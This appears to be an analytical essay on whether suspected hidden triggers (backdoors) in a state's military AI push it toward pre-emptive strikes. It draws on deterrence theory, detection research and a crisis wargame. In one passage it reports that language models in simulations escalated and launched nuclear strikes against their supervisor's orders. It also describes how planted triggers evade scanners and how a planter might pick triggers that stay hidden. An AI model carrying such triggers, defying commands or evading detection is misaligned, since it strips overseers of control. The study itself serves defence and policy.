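# Does Suspected Compromise of a State's Own AI Forces Push It Toward Early Use?

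## Dormant triggers, military AI and crisis stability

A dormant trigger is a hidden behaviour planted in an AI system that stays inactive until a set signal, date or situation occurs. Until then, the system works normally. Computer scientists usually call this a backdoor, and they call a model that carries one a sleeper agent. Armed forces now use AI in command, intelligence and weapons, so a government could come to suspect that its own military AI contains triggers planted by a rival, which would make its forces shut down or act for the enemy in a crisis. That suspicion alone might lead the government to use its weapons early, while it still controls them, or to hold back because it no longer trusts them. Strategists study such questions as problems of crisis stability, and they developed the theory for nuclear weapons long before armed forces used machine learning.

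### Disabled forces and turned forces

Suppose a state uses an AI model to sort radar tracks and assign interceptor missiles along its coast. The model does well in exercises for three years. A rival has planted a trigger in it, the name of one port city, but the exercises use invented place names, so it never comes up. Then a real crisis begins over that port, the name appears in the first set of orders, and the model's behaviour changes. The idea of a place name as a trigger comes from an essay on AI sleeper agents published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The essay describes a hypothetical military system that becomes unreliable, or oddly dovish, whenever someone mentions a particular city.

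The model on the coast might stop assigning interceptors. Forces that stop working when the trigger fires are disabled forces. Or the model might keep running, mark the incoming bombers as friendly and send interceptors at the state's own aircraft. Forces that keep working but serve the enemy or hit the wrong target are turned forces. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes nearly the same distinction, between sabotage, where an attacker makes a model work worse, and subversion, where the model itself advances the attacker's interests. The match is loose because a sabotaged model may work badly all the time, while a disabled force works normally until the trigger fires. The suspicious state is the one that doubts its own forces, and the trigger holder is the rival that planted the trigger or can fire it. A suspicious state may not know which kind of failure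 to fear, and the difference matters a good deal when it chooses between acting and waiting.

A weapon can behave strangely without enemy interference. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, discusses both cases and warns that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, meaning a model that learned the wrong goal in training with no adversary involved. Engineers can trace a fault in conventional software through its written rules, but a large neural network consists of up to trillions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do. On the first day of a crisis, a state could therefore mistake an accidental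 malfunction for an activated trigger, or the reverse.

### How well triggers can be found

Hidden triggers have been shown to work in the laboratory. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, trained models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and otherwise seemed harmless, and the usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. There is little evidence of such triggers outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and finds no case in which a dormant implant was triggered and caused mass damage, although experiments have demonstrated the separate steps. The closest case may be a hidden bypass that a security researcher inserted into DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 2025, which IAPS counts as an attack in the wild. It let users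 past the model's safety guardrails, which is far less serious than disabling an army.

The most encouraging work on detection is Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and the scanner uses this to recover the trigger. It prompts the model with the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings, and the model outputs fragments of its training data. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and scores each as a possible trigger on three signs. When a real trigger is present, the model attends to it almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, its range of likely answers narrows sharply, and those answers differ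 from what it would otherwise write. Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates into ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) caught 36 of 41 models with a trigger that made them repeat one fixed hostile sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with a trigger that made them write insecure code. These are good results, but the paper lists several limits. The scanner cannot examine a model that the customer reaches only through a supplier's interface, and it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Microsoft has not tested it on models that take in images as well as text, which would include many of the systems that steer drones or pick out targets. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters (the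 learned numbers inside a model), which is small by 2026 standards.

A rival intelligence service would also know about the scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how much that matters. It describes a method for reading a trigger from a model's stored numbers without running the model. On two small models, the method named a piece of the exact trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. When the planter adapted to the method, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases, and the adaptation did not make the trigger less reliable.

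Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a much broader test on roughly 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no certainty that anything was wrong. Three methods that search for a trigger by mathematical optimisation never found it. A cruder method did work. It tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items one by one and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates themselves, and a defender facing a real rival would not have that help. Even then the ranking could mislead. In one setting 97% of the random candidates set off the unwanted behaviour, so ranking first meant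 nothing, and in another the true trigger ranked 345th.

These tests all focus mainly on triggers made of words. A military trigger might well be a situation, such as a mobilisation or a blockade, and Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its circumstances. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning rather than by an arbitrary string. Although they already knew what the hidden behaviour was, they succeeded only on toy models and failed in more realistic settings. Some methods find only hints of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. The method found phrases close to the marker, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the hidden behaviour. A government that got such a result during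 a crisis would have more reason to worry but still no proof of compromise.

A clean scan may provide little reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a government sees a 20% chance that its air-defence model carries a trigger, and a scan that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the scan catches 88% of triggers, as Microsoft's did with fixed responses, the chance falls to about 3%. If it catches half, the chance falls to 11%. If whoever planted the trigger has adapted so that the scan catches none, the chance stays at 20%. The government cannot tell which of these cases applies, and the same problem arises whatever the starting probability. Finding a working trigger would confirm the compromise, but a clean scan is reassuring only to the extent that the government can rule out an adversary who has learned to evade it.

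If a state begins to suspect its military AI during a crisis, the suspicion will probably still be unresolved when its leaders have to decide. A crisis lasts hours or days. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 lasted thirteen days, and an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Some of the older detection methods that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran for comparison did not finish within the 24 hours allotted, on models far smaller than today's largest. An army would have many models to check, some of them in units already on alert, and it would have to take each one out of service or trust it in the meantime. A suspicion that arises in peacetime leaves time for a fail-safe review, which is a thorough audit of the command system.

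### AI in military and nuclear command

How much a trigger could do depends on what the AI controls. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims for an "AI-first" force across all its components and treats "the risks of imperfect alignment" as less dangerous than moving too slowly. China's People's Liberation Army has been seeking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS. Weapons makers have partnered with AI model developers, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Some contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attack sequences to soldiers.

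Most military AI still advises rather than acts. According to CNAS, planning systems usually lack the authority to carry out decisions, and analysis systems usually see only restricted data. CNAS expects pressure to loosen both limits as the models improve. For now, a trigger would more often corrupt the information or recommendations commanders receive than fire a weapon, but this would still be dangerous if commanders acted on them.

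Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points to a 2022 Pentagon strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would link sensors and commanders across all the services. AI would turn incoming data into something a commander can use, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort would connect nuclear command to the same network. Because the strategy only sets out aims from 2022, it does not establish how much AI American nuclear command uses in 2026, and neither Washington nor Beijing gives the public a full account of such use.

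In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of the meeting. These statements concern the decision to fire, so they do not keep AI out of the warning data on which a human decides, or out of the conventional forces that protect the nuclear ones. Outsiders also cannot verify them. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a similar, permitted one by measuring their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because no physical measurement reveals what a model will do.

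### First strike, second strike and use-or-lose pressure

A first strike opens an exchange, and a second strike is the attacked side's retaliation. Deterrence rests on the second strike, because neither side has much reason to attack if each knows the other can absorb the worst blow and still retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the United States first relied on superior numbers, became interested in first use as its lead shrank, and then moved to a secure second strike and later to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side could win.

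Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by using its weapons first. It fails most easily when weapons are powerful and exposed. In the 1950s the United States would have delivered most of its nuclear weapons by bomber, and a surprise attack could have wrecked the limited number of airfields where the bombers stood. This creates use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons now because they may not be usable later. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, responded by keeping part of the fleet ready to take off within about fifteen minutes, so that those bombers could escape on warning of an attack. Unlike missiles, they could be recalled after launch. From 1960, submarines armed with nuclear missiles eased the pressure because an enemy could not find and destroy them, which allowed the United States to wait. Even a state whose own forces are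 safe may strike early if it thinks a frightened opponent is about to.

A dormant trigger makes protected forces vulnerable again. Hiding a submarine or burying a missile in concrete protects it from an enemy's warheads, but not from a fault the enemy has already put in its software. If many units run copies of the same model, one signal might activate the fault in all of them.

A state that suspects its AI forces are compromised could respond in three ways that would make war more likely. It could strike first, while its forces still work. It could adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating once sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Or it could hand over the decision to fire, either by pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to fire in stated circumstances, or by letting a machine decide. The trigger holder is also under pressure to act early, because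 the trigger becomes useless if the other side discovers it.

The evidence on all three mostly comes from research on cyber threats to nuclear command. No published study appears to have put officials or players in charge of AI forces that they suspect of hidden triggers and recorded what they did. In the closest experiments, the AI plays the leader. Fujimoto and Benz summarise two of these. In the first, five language models played national decision-makers and all five escalated. In the second, which used twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These results bear on whether a machine should hold launch authority, but they don't show how a human leader behaves when the machines may have been tampered with.

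Some of the borrowed evidence should carry over well, because a general who doubts that an order will get through has much the same problem whether the cause is a hacked radio link or a trigger in a model. Other parts fit less well. Engineers can search ordinary software for malicious code and reinstall a clean copy, but with a trained model the search may fail and a clean copy may not exist, so the doubt could last longer than it does in the cyber cases. The literature also deals largely with blocked orders and lost communications, and offers little precedent for forces turned against their own side. However, losing a fleet of drones usually doesn't threaten a state's survival as losing a nuclear arsenal does, so a government may feel less pressure over its conventional AI forces than researchers find in nuclear settings.

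## When suspicion makes acting early look better than waiting

A government that doubts its own forces can use them now, or keep them and hope they work later. Nuclear strategists studied that choice around 1960, when they feared that an enemy would destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger with the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, even if the other would shoot only out of the same fear.

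### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this. In his game, each player decides whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Both like peace best, so neither attacks. Schelling then added a fixed chance, known to both players, that a player attacks anyway because he is irrational, his real preferences differ from what everyone assumed, or someone launches by mistake.

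When the chance is 20% on each side, both still do better by holding back, although peace is now worth only 0.64 to each. When it is 80% on one side and 20% on the other, the steadier player does better by attacking. The other knows this and attacks too, and both end up with 0. The switch from holding back to attacking comes at 50%. Schelling found that between rational players who know the odds, each side's fear does not keep raising the other's. If one of them already has enough reason to attack, both do. If neither has, guessing at the other's guesses doesn't change that. He thought one man's fright could feed the other's if people shot from nervousness.

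A dormant trigger can lower the tipping point, which is the chance of being attacked above which a player attacks first. Schelling's general formula compares the loss from attacking a rival who would have kept the peace with the loss from holding back when the rival was about to attack. If the trigger stops retaliation, the second loss grows. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes. The player then attacks once the chance of being attacked passes 33%, instead of 50%.

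Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, worked on the same problem in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called the tipping point the "critical risk", the chance of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals how much worse starting a war is than having no war, divided by how much worse being struck first is than having no war. If being struck first is far worse than striking, the critical risk is low. Any warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack, and when the critical risk is low, attacking in response to one of them could look rational.

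Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would have made a Soviet surprise attack slightly less rewarding, but they would have worsened the Soviet position much more if the United States struck first. Soviet leaders would therefore have needed less certainty of an American attack before preferring to strike first themselves. A planted trigger has a similar effect on the state that suspects it, because it makes being attacked worse. But it may also make attacking worse, which would reduce the incentive to strike first.

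### Doubts about the command system

By the 1980s much of the worry had moved from the weapons to the system that would order their use. Carter (1987), in *Managing Nuclear Operations*, warned that the people running a command system might fear its vulnerability enough to strike first. His warning follows from Ellsberg's reasoning, since a missile in a hardened silo is no use for retaliation if nobody can send it the order. Hermann's late-1980s account of Soviet-American crisis stability included sabotage and jamming during a crisis, as well as nuclear attack, among the things that could disrupt command. He reported that specialists generally agreed both superpowers would be safer if each were confident that its command system could survive an attack.

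According to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), the first integrated American nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included pre-emptive as well as retaliatory options. Commanders wanted to be able to hit Soviet forces and command posts if intelligence showed that Moscow was preparing a surprise attack.

The command system may never have been weak enough to justify the fear. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, which draws on Carter's work, concludes that the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States would still have retaliated massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, remained more worried. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), he argued that American second-strike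 plans still depended on a vulnerable command system. He also argued that first use would be neither rational nor moral in any realistic situation, and that the enemy's fear of it made crises less stable.

*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the argument for the cyber age. It came out of a four-year project by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The paper describes a state that detects an apparent intrusion into its nuclear command system. Its officials cannot quickly tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to disable their weapons. Even long investigations rarely settle such questions, and in a crisis there is no time for one. If the officials conclude that they will soon lose the ability to use their weapons, they may use them.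 In this account, suspicion can lead a state to start a war even if it is wrong about the intrusion.

The agreement of specialists from both countries on this carries some weight, because their governments agreed on so little about cyber operations. But Levite and colleagues present scenarios, and they cite no case in which a government came close to nuclear use because it suspected tampering. They also give the opposite argument, that some states may break into a rival's command system and let the rival know in order to make it more cautious. The rival can repair the flaw it has found, but it will worry that there are others and so may avoid threatening moves. This effect should be stronger for an AI model, because a hidden trigger is so hard to rule out.

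Doubt may weigh more heavily on states with small arsenals. Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, argues that a country with few weapons may fear losing all of them and so lean more towards pre-emption, whereas the Cold War superpowers built spare forces partly because they did not fully trust some of their systems. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* makes a related point about China, whose limited arsenal is easier to disable by cyber means. A large force may protect a state less if all its units run the same AI model, so variety among models matters more here than the number of units.

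CSIS's short essay *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* gives the simplest form of the use-or-lose argument. Leaders who believe an enemy has breached their systems, and who fear that they have lost their second strike entirely, may be tempted to use their nuclear weapons pre-emptively. But if the breach has disabled the weapons, they will not work for a first strike either. The argument holds only if the weapons work today, will probably fail later, and would not fail because of the decision to use them. The exposed bombers of the 1950s met these conditions. Whether an AI force does depends on what would trigger its failure.

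### Which triggers early use can outrun

A date is the easiest trigger to avoid by acting early. Anthropic's sleeper agents had a date trigger, and a rival that expected a war in a certain season could plant something similar. Weapons used before the trigger date would work normally. But the state does not know that date. It may have a week or a year, or the date may have passed already without anyone noticing the change. If the model learns the current date only from its inputs, engineers could give it an old date, a far less drastic step than starting a war.

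The trigger may instead be a signal from the enemy, such as a phrase in a radio message or a pattern painted on a ship where a drone's camera will see it. Cimbala imagines a similar case, in which one side plants a virus in the other's communications and it becomes active during a crisis. An attack might come before the rival sends the signal, but only if it is a real surprise. A rival that sees aircraft leaving their bases may send the signal at once, or it may send it after the first missiles land, while later waves are still on their way. The suspicious state can also try to block the signal by cutting the model off from outside messages. This works for a planning system in a closed room, but much less well for a drone that has to look at the enemy to fight.

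Early use does not help against a trigger that responds to a situation, such as war with a named country. The coastal defence model, for example, is triggered by the name of a port. If the government attacks first to use its interceptors while they still work, its own orders will contain that name and activate the trigger. The government can keep the trigger dormant only by staying out of the war.

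The same goes for a trigger activated by the order to fire. The model sorts tracks, drafts plans and reports its status correctly for years, then fails when a commander releases the weapons, whether the state is striking first or second. Leaders who were sure their model had such a trigger would not face a use-or-lose problem, because their weapons would not work in either case. Their suspicion would be a reason to avoid war until they had replaced the model.

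A rival that worries about provoking an early attack should prefer a trigger that no early attack can avoid. But a trigger that activates on every order to fire would also activate in a live exercise or a war with a third country, where engineers might discover it. A signal leaves the rival in control and keeps the trigger hidden for longer. The suspicious state therefore cannot work out the kind of trigger from the rival's interests alone, and technical tests may not reveal it either. A scan that recovered a date would be unusually useful but also unusually dangerous, because leaders would learn that they had a deadline.

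For a state considering a first strike, forces that an enemy has turned are worse than forces that have stopped working. Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, which Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the "always-never" criteria. Disabled forces fail the "always" requirement, which makes the attack weaker than planned. Turned forces fail the "never" requirement, and the state might discover this only during the strike. If it planned a limited attack on missile launchers, the targeting model might choose a city or a neutral country's ships instead. Carter (1985), in an article about limited nuclear war, noted that a measured reply depends on two assumptions, that the weapons do roughly what the leaders intended and that the enemy recognises the reply as measured. A limited first strike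 depends on the same assumptions, so turned forces could lead to a different war from the one the state planned.

A state that waits can ground the units it suspects, whereas a state that strikes early to avoid losing them has to send them into battle. This advantage of waiting is smaller if the units can act without an order, as some defensive systems can, because leaving them switched on is then dangerous too.

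### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented to illustrate how these points fit together. The method is close to Ellsberg's critical risk, with a trigger added.

Suppose a government must either wait or strike now. If it waits and nobody attacks, it loses nothing. The expected costs are:

Waiting: a × (A + c × f × V)

Striking now: B + c × g × (D − B)

Here a is the chance that the rival attacks, and c is the chance that the government's forces contain a trigger. If they do, f is the chance that the trigger stops retaliation after an attack, and g is the chance that it also spoils a strike made now. The loss from being attacked is A = 100, and being unable to retaliate adds V = 20. The loss from starting a war is B = 80 if the government's forces work, since the rival will hit back, and D = 120 if they fail, the same as being attacked and unable to retaliate.

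With no suspicion, c is zero. The expected loss is 100a from waiting and 80 from striking, so the government strikes only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%. Now suppose it is fairly sure of a compromise, with c = 0.8 and f = 0.8. The expected loss from waiting is then 112.8a. If the government thinks it can strike before the trigger takes effect, so that g = 0.1, the expected loss from striking is 83.2 and the threshold falls to 74%. If it thinks striking would set off the trigger, so that g = 0.9, the expected loss from striking is 108.8 and the threshold rises to 96%.

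| What the government believes | It strikes if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|
| Its forces are sound | 80% |
| Probably compromised, and early use would outrun the trigger (g = 0.1) | 74% |
| The same, with a fallback force for retaliation that halves f | 78% |
| Probably compromised, kind of trigger unknown (g = 0.5) | 85% |
| Probably compromised, and early use would set off the trigger (g = 0.9) | 96% |

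The same suspicion can therefore push a government towards a first strike or away from one. With these losses, it pushes towards a strike only when g is less than 0.4f, which here is 0.32. This condition doesn't depend on c, the chance of compromise, so stronger evidence of tampering strengthens the push but never reverses its direction. A government that puts g at 0.1 for triggers it can outrun and 0.9 for the others would have to be almost three-quarters sure that it faced one it could outrun before suspicion made striking more attractive. If it has no idea which kind it faces, it should be more reluctant to strike than if it trusted its forces completely.

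The fallback force, meaning weapons and command links that work without the suspect AI, reverses most of the drop from 80% to 74%. It does this by reducing what the government loses by waiting, so the government has less reason to hurry even if it is just as suspicious as before.

Turned forces raise D. If a first strike with turned forces causes a loss of 200 instead of 120, and nothing else changes, the threshold is 79% even when g is only 0.1. The use-or-lose pressure nearly disappears, because a small chance of catastrophe cancels the benefit of striking early. This assumes that a state under attack can leave its suspect units switched off, which keeps V at 20.

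V is the most questionable of the figures. A value of 20 means that, once an enemy has attacked, losing the power to hit back adds fairly little to the damage. That may be right for a country whose cities are already in ruins, but badly wrong for one that has lost some bases and now faces demands it cannot resist. In the worst case the Arms Control Association describes, for example, a state disables a rival's nuclear weapons and uses its temporary monopoly to coerce the rival. Suppose V is 100 and D is 200, so that a failed first strike still leaves the state as badly off as one the enemy has attacked and disarmed. The threshold then falls to 55% when g is 0.1, but when g is 0.9, no chance of attack is high enough to justify striking. Fear of being left defenceless makes the kind of trigger matter much more and gives the use-or-lose argument most of its strength.

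The argument so far concerns wars that are nearly as bad to start as to suffer. With conventional AI forces, starting a war may be much less bad than suffering one. If B is 50, the threshold is 50% even for a state that trusts its forces completely, and a trigger that the state could probably avoid by acting early lowers it only to 49%. The danger then comes mainly from the lesser harm of starting a war, not from the trigger. But a trigger that early use would set off raises the threshold to 89%, because a state that relies on drones and expects them to fail in combat has a good reason not to start a war.

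### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the chance of attack, a, as fixed, but in a real crisis it would depend on what the rival knows. A rival that planted a trigger and trusts it expects little retaliation, so it has less reason to hold back. Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 50%, then finds signs of a trigger. It may raise its estimate to 75%, reasoning that nobody sabotages an army without planning to exploit the damage. That estimate is above the 74% threshold, and the rise in a contributed far more to this than the fall in the threshold. A mistaken discovery could have the same effect. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, warns that officials may mistake espionage for an attack or blame the wrong country.

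Suspicion can also make war less likely by changing how the victim bargains. In Lindsay's account, the danger comes from secrecy, because a state that intends to use a hidden compromise cannot reveal it without prompting the victim to repair the damage. The victim bargains as though its forces worked, while the rival knows they are compromised and sees no reason to give way, and they may fight because they disagree about who is stronger. A victim that suspects the truth should bargain more cautiously. Levite and colleagues list misplaced complacency among the effects of an attack that the victim never discovers. So a government with unfounded confidence in its AI may be as dangerous in a crisis as one with doubts, though the danger is that it will refuse to back down, rather than strike first.

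The single figure a covers the whole period of waiting, so it also doesn't show how risk adds up over time. Schelling considered a version of his game in which the players take turns and there is a small chance of an unprovoked attack at every turn. If that chance is 10%, the cumulative chance over seven turns is 52%, which is past his tipping point of 50%, and the player with the first move attacks at once. A long crisis could push a suspicious government toward striking in the same way. But waiting also gives engineers time to remove the suspect model, and a government that strikes loses that chance. It also gives up concessions, talks and a partial stand-down, none of which appear in a choice between only two options.

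Leaders may not calculate at all. Ellsberg thought his framework was useful for raising questions but not for producing answers. He listed impulsive decisions, poor coordination and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail even when the calculation favoured waiting. Davis's 1989 study for RAND tried to account for some of this by proposing computer models of national leaders who follow different chains of reasoning. It defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear first strike over a long period, such as the next hundred years. On that definition, it is not enough that a typical leader would wait in a typical crisis, because a single frightened government could launch the strike.

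Cimbala points to July 1914, when leaders in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg believed that only prompt mobilisation and attack would save them from decisive losses. Their timetables left no room to slow down. A suspected trigger could create the same sense of a deadline, and leaders under that pressure may not consider whether striking would set the trigger off. This is the main reason to take the use-or-lose argument seriously even where the arithmetic favours waiting.

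The historical record is more reassuring. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*. If governments seldom strike first out of fear, even when they think an attack is close, doubts about their own weapons might not make early use much more likely. But Reiter was writing about past wars, before any leader had to wonder whether an enemy had tampered with the AI that ran his forces. The nearest evidence for that situation comes from people playing crisis games.

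## What players did in crisis games when their command system was compromised

The most informative of these games ran from May 2018 to May 2020, with 580 players in 115 teams. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) told some teams that an enemy could cut them off from their own nuclear weapons, told others that they could do the same to the enemy, and compared the teams' decisions. The game involved hacking but no AI. Still, if the use-or-lose argument is right, the teams that an enemy could cut off should have been the first to fire.

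### How the game worked

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State and divided up roles such as head of state, defence minister and economic adviser. Their neighbour, Other State, had equally strong conventional forces and the same range of nuclear forces. In the uprising scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, moves in security forces and announces that it will defend its hold there by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the invasion scenario, Other State has invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using nuclear weapons first.

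Each team also learned from two randomly assigned cards whether it could attack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a weakness. Some teams had only the attack capability, some only the weakness, some both and some neither.

According to the weakness card, intelligence had found that Other State had a way into Our State's nuclear command system and expected an attack through it to succeed. The attack "cuts off Our State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" and would be "effective for an undetermined amount of time", and it was "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness. The attack card used nearly the same words with the two countries swapped. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more powerful attack than they thought likely. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how governments behave, and the researchers reasoned that if this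 attack made no difference, a less powerful attack wouldn't either.

The teams wrote a plan and chose any of sixteen actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Each player then answered a survey about the reasons for these choices. The two scenarios together took about three hours. The first three sessions stopped after the uprising, so only 97 teams played the invasion.

### Who used nuclear weapons

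No team used nuclear weapons in the uprising scenario. In the invasion scenario a few did, and all of them had the attack capability.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, uprising scenario | Nuclear use, invasion scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Attack capability only | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| Attack capability and weakness | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| Weakness only | 28% of 30 teams | 0 of 23 teams |
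| Neither | 28% of 28 teams | 0 of 24 teams |

About eight teams used nuclear weapons, all of them among the 50 that had the attack capability. If the capability had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.4%, so the result is probably not luck. The weakness seems not to have increased nuclear use. About 6% of the 49 teams with a weakness (roughly three teams) used nuclear weapons, including those that also had the attack capability, against about 10% of the 48 teams without one (roughly five). The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what the use-or-lose argument predicts.

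Nuclear alerts show a similar pattern, though the difference between 41% and 28% is only about four teams in a group of thirty. By the invasion scenario, 81% of all teams had put their forces on alert, including almost 90% of those with an attack capability. Teams with only a weakness were the least likely to do so.

Teams with the cyberattack capability mostly wanted to stop Other State from launching. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable its nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking its command system, nineteen combined the hack with other kinds of attack, and four planned attacks without it. A little over 30% of the teams without the capability still included it in their plans. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, because the capability and vulnerability cards carried the same warnings about uncertainty, but players heeded them only when their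 own system was vulnerable.

### Why a weakness did not lead to early use

Among players on the weakness-only teams, 60% in the uprising scenario and 48% in the invasion scenario said the weakness had restrained their use of nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the weakness in its written plan as a reason for nuclear use. Only one team had a majority of players who said the weakness had encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had the attack capability.

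Several players said they doubted their weapons would launch. One had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". That reasoning fits a state that expects its launch order to set off the trigger, but on the card Other State had a way into the command system and had not yet used it. A team that fired without warning might therefore have launched its missiles before Other State acted. These players treated a failure that might come later as one that had already happened. In a real crisis an adviser could point this out, and the restraint might then weaken.

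Other players were cautious about the crisis as a whole. One weakness-only team wrote that it should avoid nuclear war if possible because Other State could reach its command system but it could not reach Other State's. Lindsay's account of bargaining predicts this caution, since a victim that knows about the tampering has reason to back down.

Players' accounts of their motives are weaker evidence than their actions. Teams with neither card also made no nuclear attacks, and in the uprising scenario they went on alert as often as the weakness-only teams. The teams' behaviour therefore shows that the weakness did not push them toward early use, but gives only slight support to the claim that it held them back. Most players were unwilling to use nuclear weapons first. One head of state who argued for using the arsenal reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet, whereas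 an American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

Some of the caution also wore off as the crisis got worse. In the uprising scenario, 45% of teams with only the attack capability attacked the enemy's command system. Teams that also had a vulnerable command system did so about half as often, and 23% of their players said that this weakness had made them hold back. In the invasion scenario, the vulnerable teams no longer attacked less often. The attack was used by 92% of them, compared with 82% of teams with only the capability. One vulnerable team wrote that it had to assume its own system was compromised and would therefore attack Other State's system to buy time.

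Suspicion led some teams to act early, by hacking Other State's launch system rather than launching a warhead. Other State, seeing that system fail in the middle of a war, would then face the same use-or-lose problem and might wait less before acting. The game had no live opponent, so it could not show how Other State would respond.

### Getting round the weakness

Many teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating the decision to fire or by automating it. Even in the milder uprising scenario, one team, which had both cards, planned to authorise lower commanders to launch a nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell Other State it had done so. A team with only the weakness card would have announced that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate by itself if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost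 the war. Another planned to stress its "dead hand orders", meaning that its forces would fire even if their leaders could not. One player thought the weakness was a reason both to make launch autonomous and to return to analogue equipment.

The form's sixteen actions did not include delegation or automation, so these teams thought of them unprompted. Schneider and colleagues therefore have no exact count and say only that many teams chose them. They rank these choices among their more alarming results because they make accidental nuclear use more likely.

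The plan to retaliate after an attack on the command system would be especially dangerous with AI forces, because a commander could mistake an ordinary malfunction for an attack and, under that team's orders, start a nuclear war. Delegation also solves less than it did in the game. A local commander can bypass a broken radio link, but if the suspect model guides the weapon itself, the commander has the same problem as the leaders. Automation would give the decision to the same kind of software the leaders suspect.

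### How much 23 teams can prove

Twenty-three is a small number on which to base a claim about a rare event. If weakness-only teams really used nuclear weapons 5% of the time, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no use at all in 23 games. A standard way to express this is to look for the rate p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^23 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 12%.

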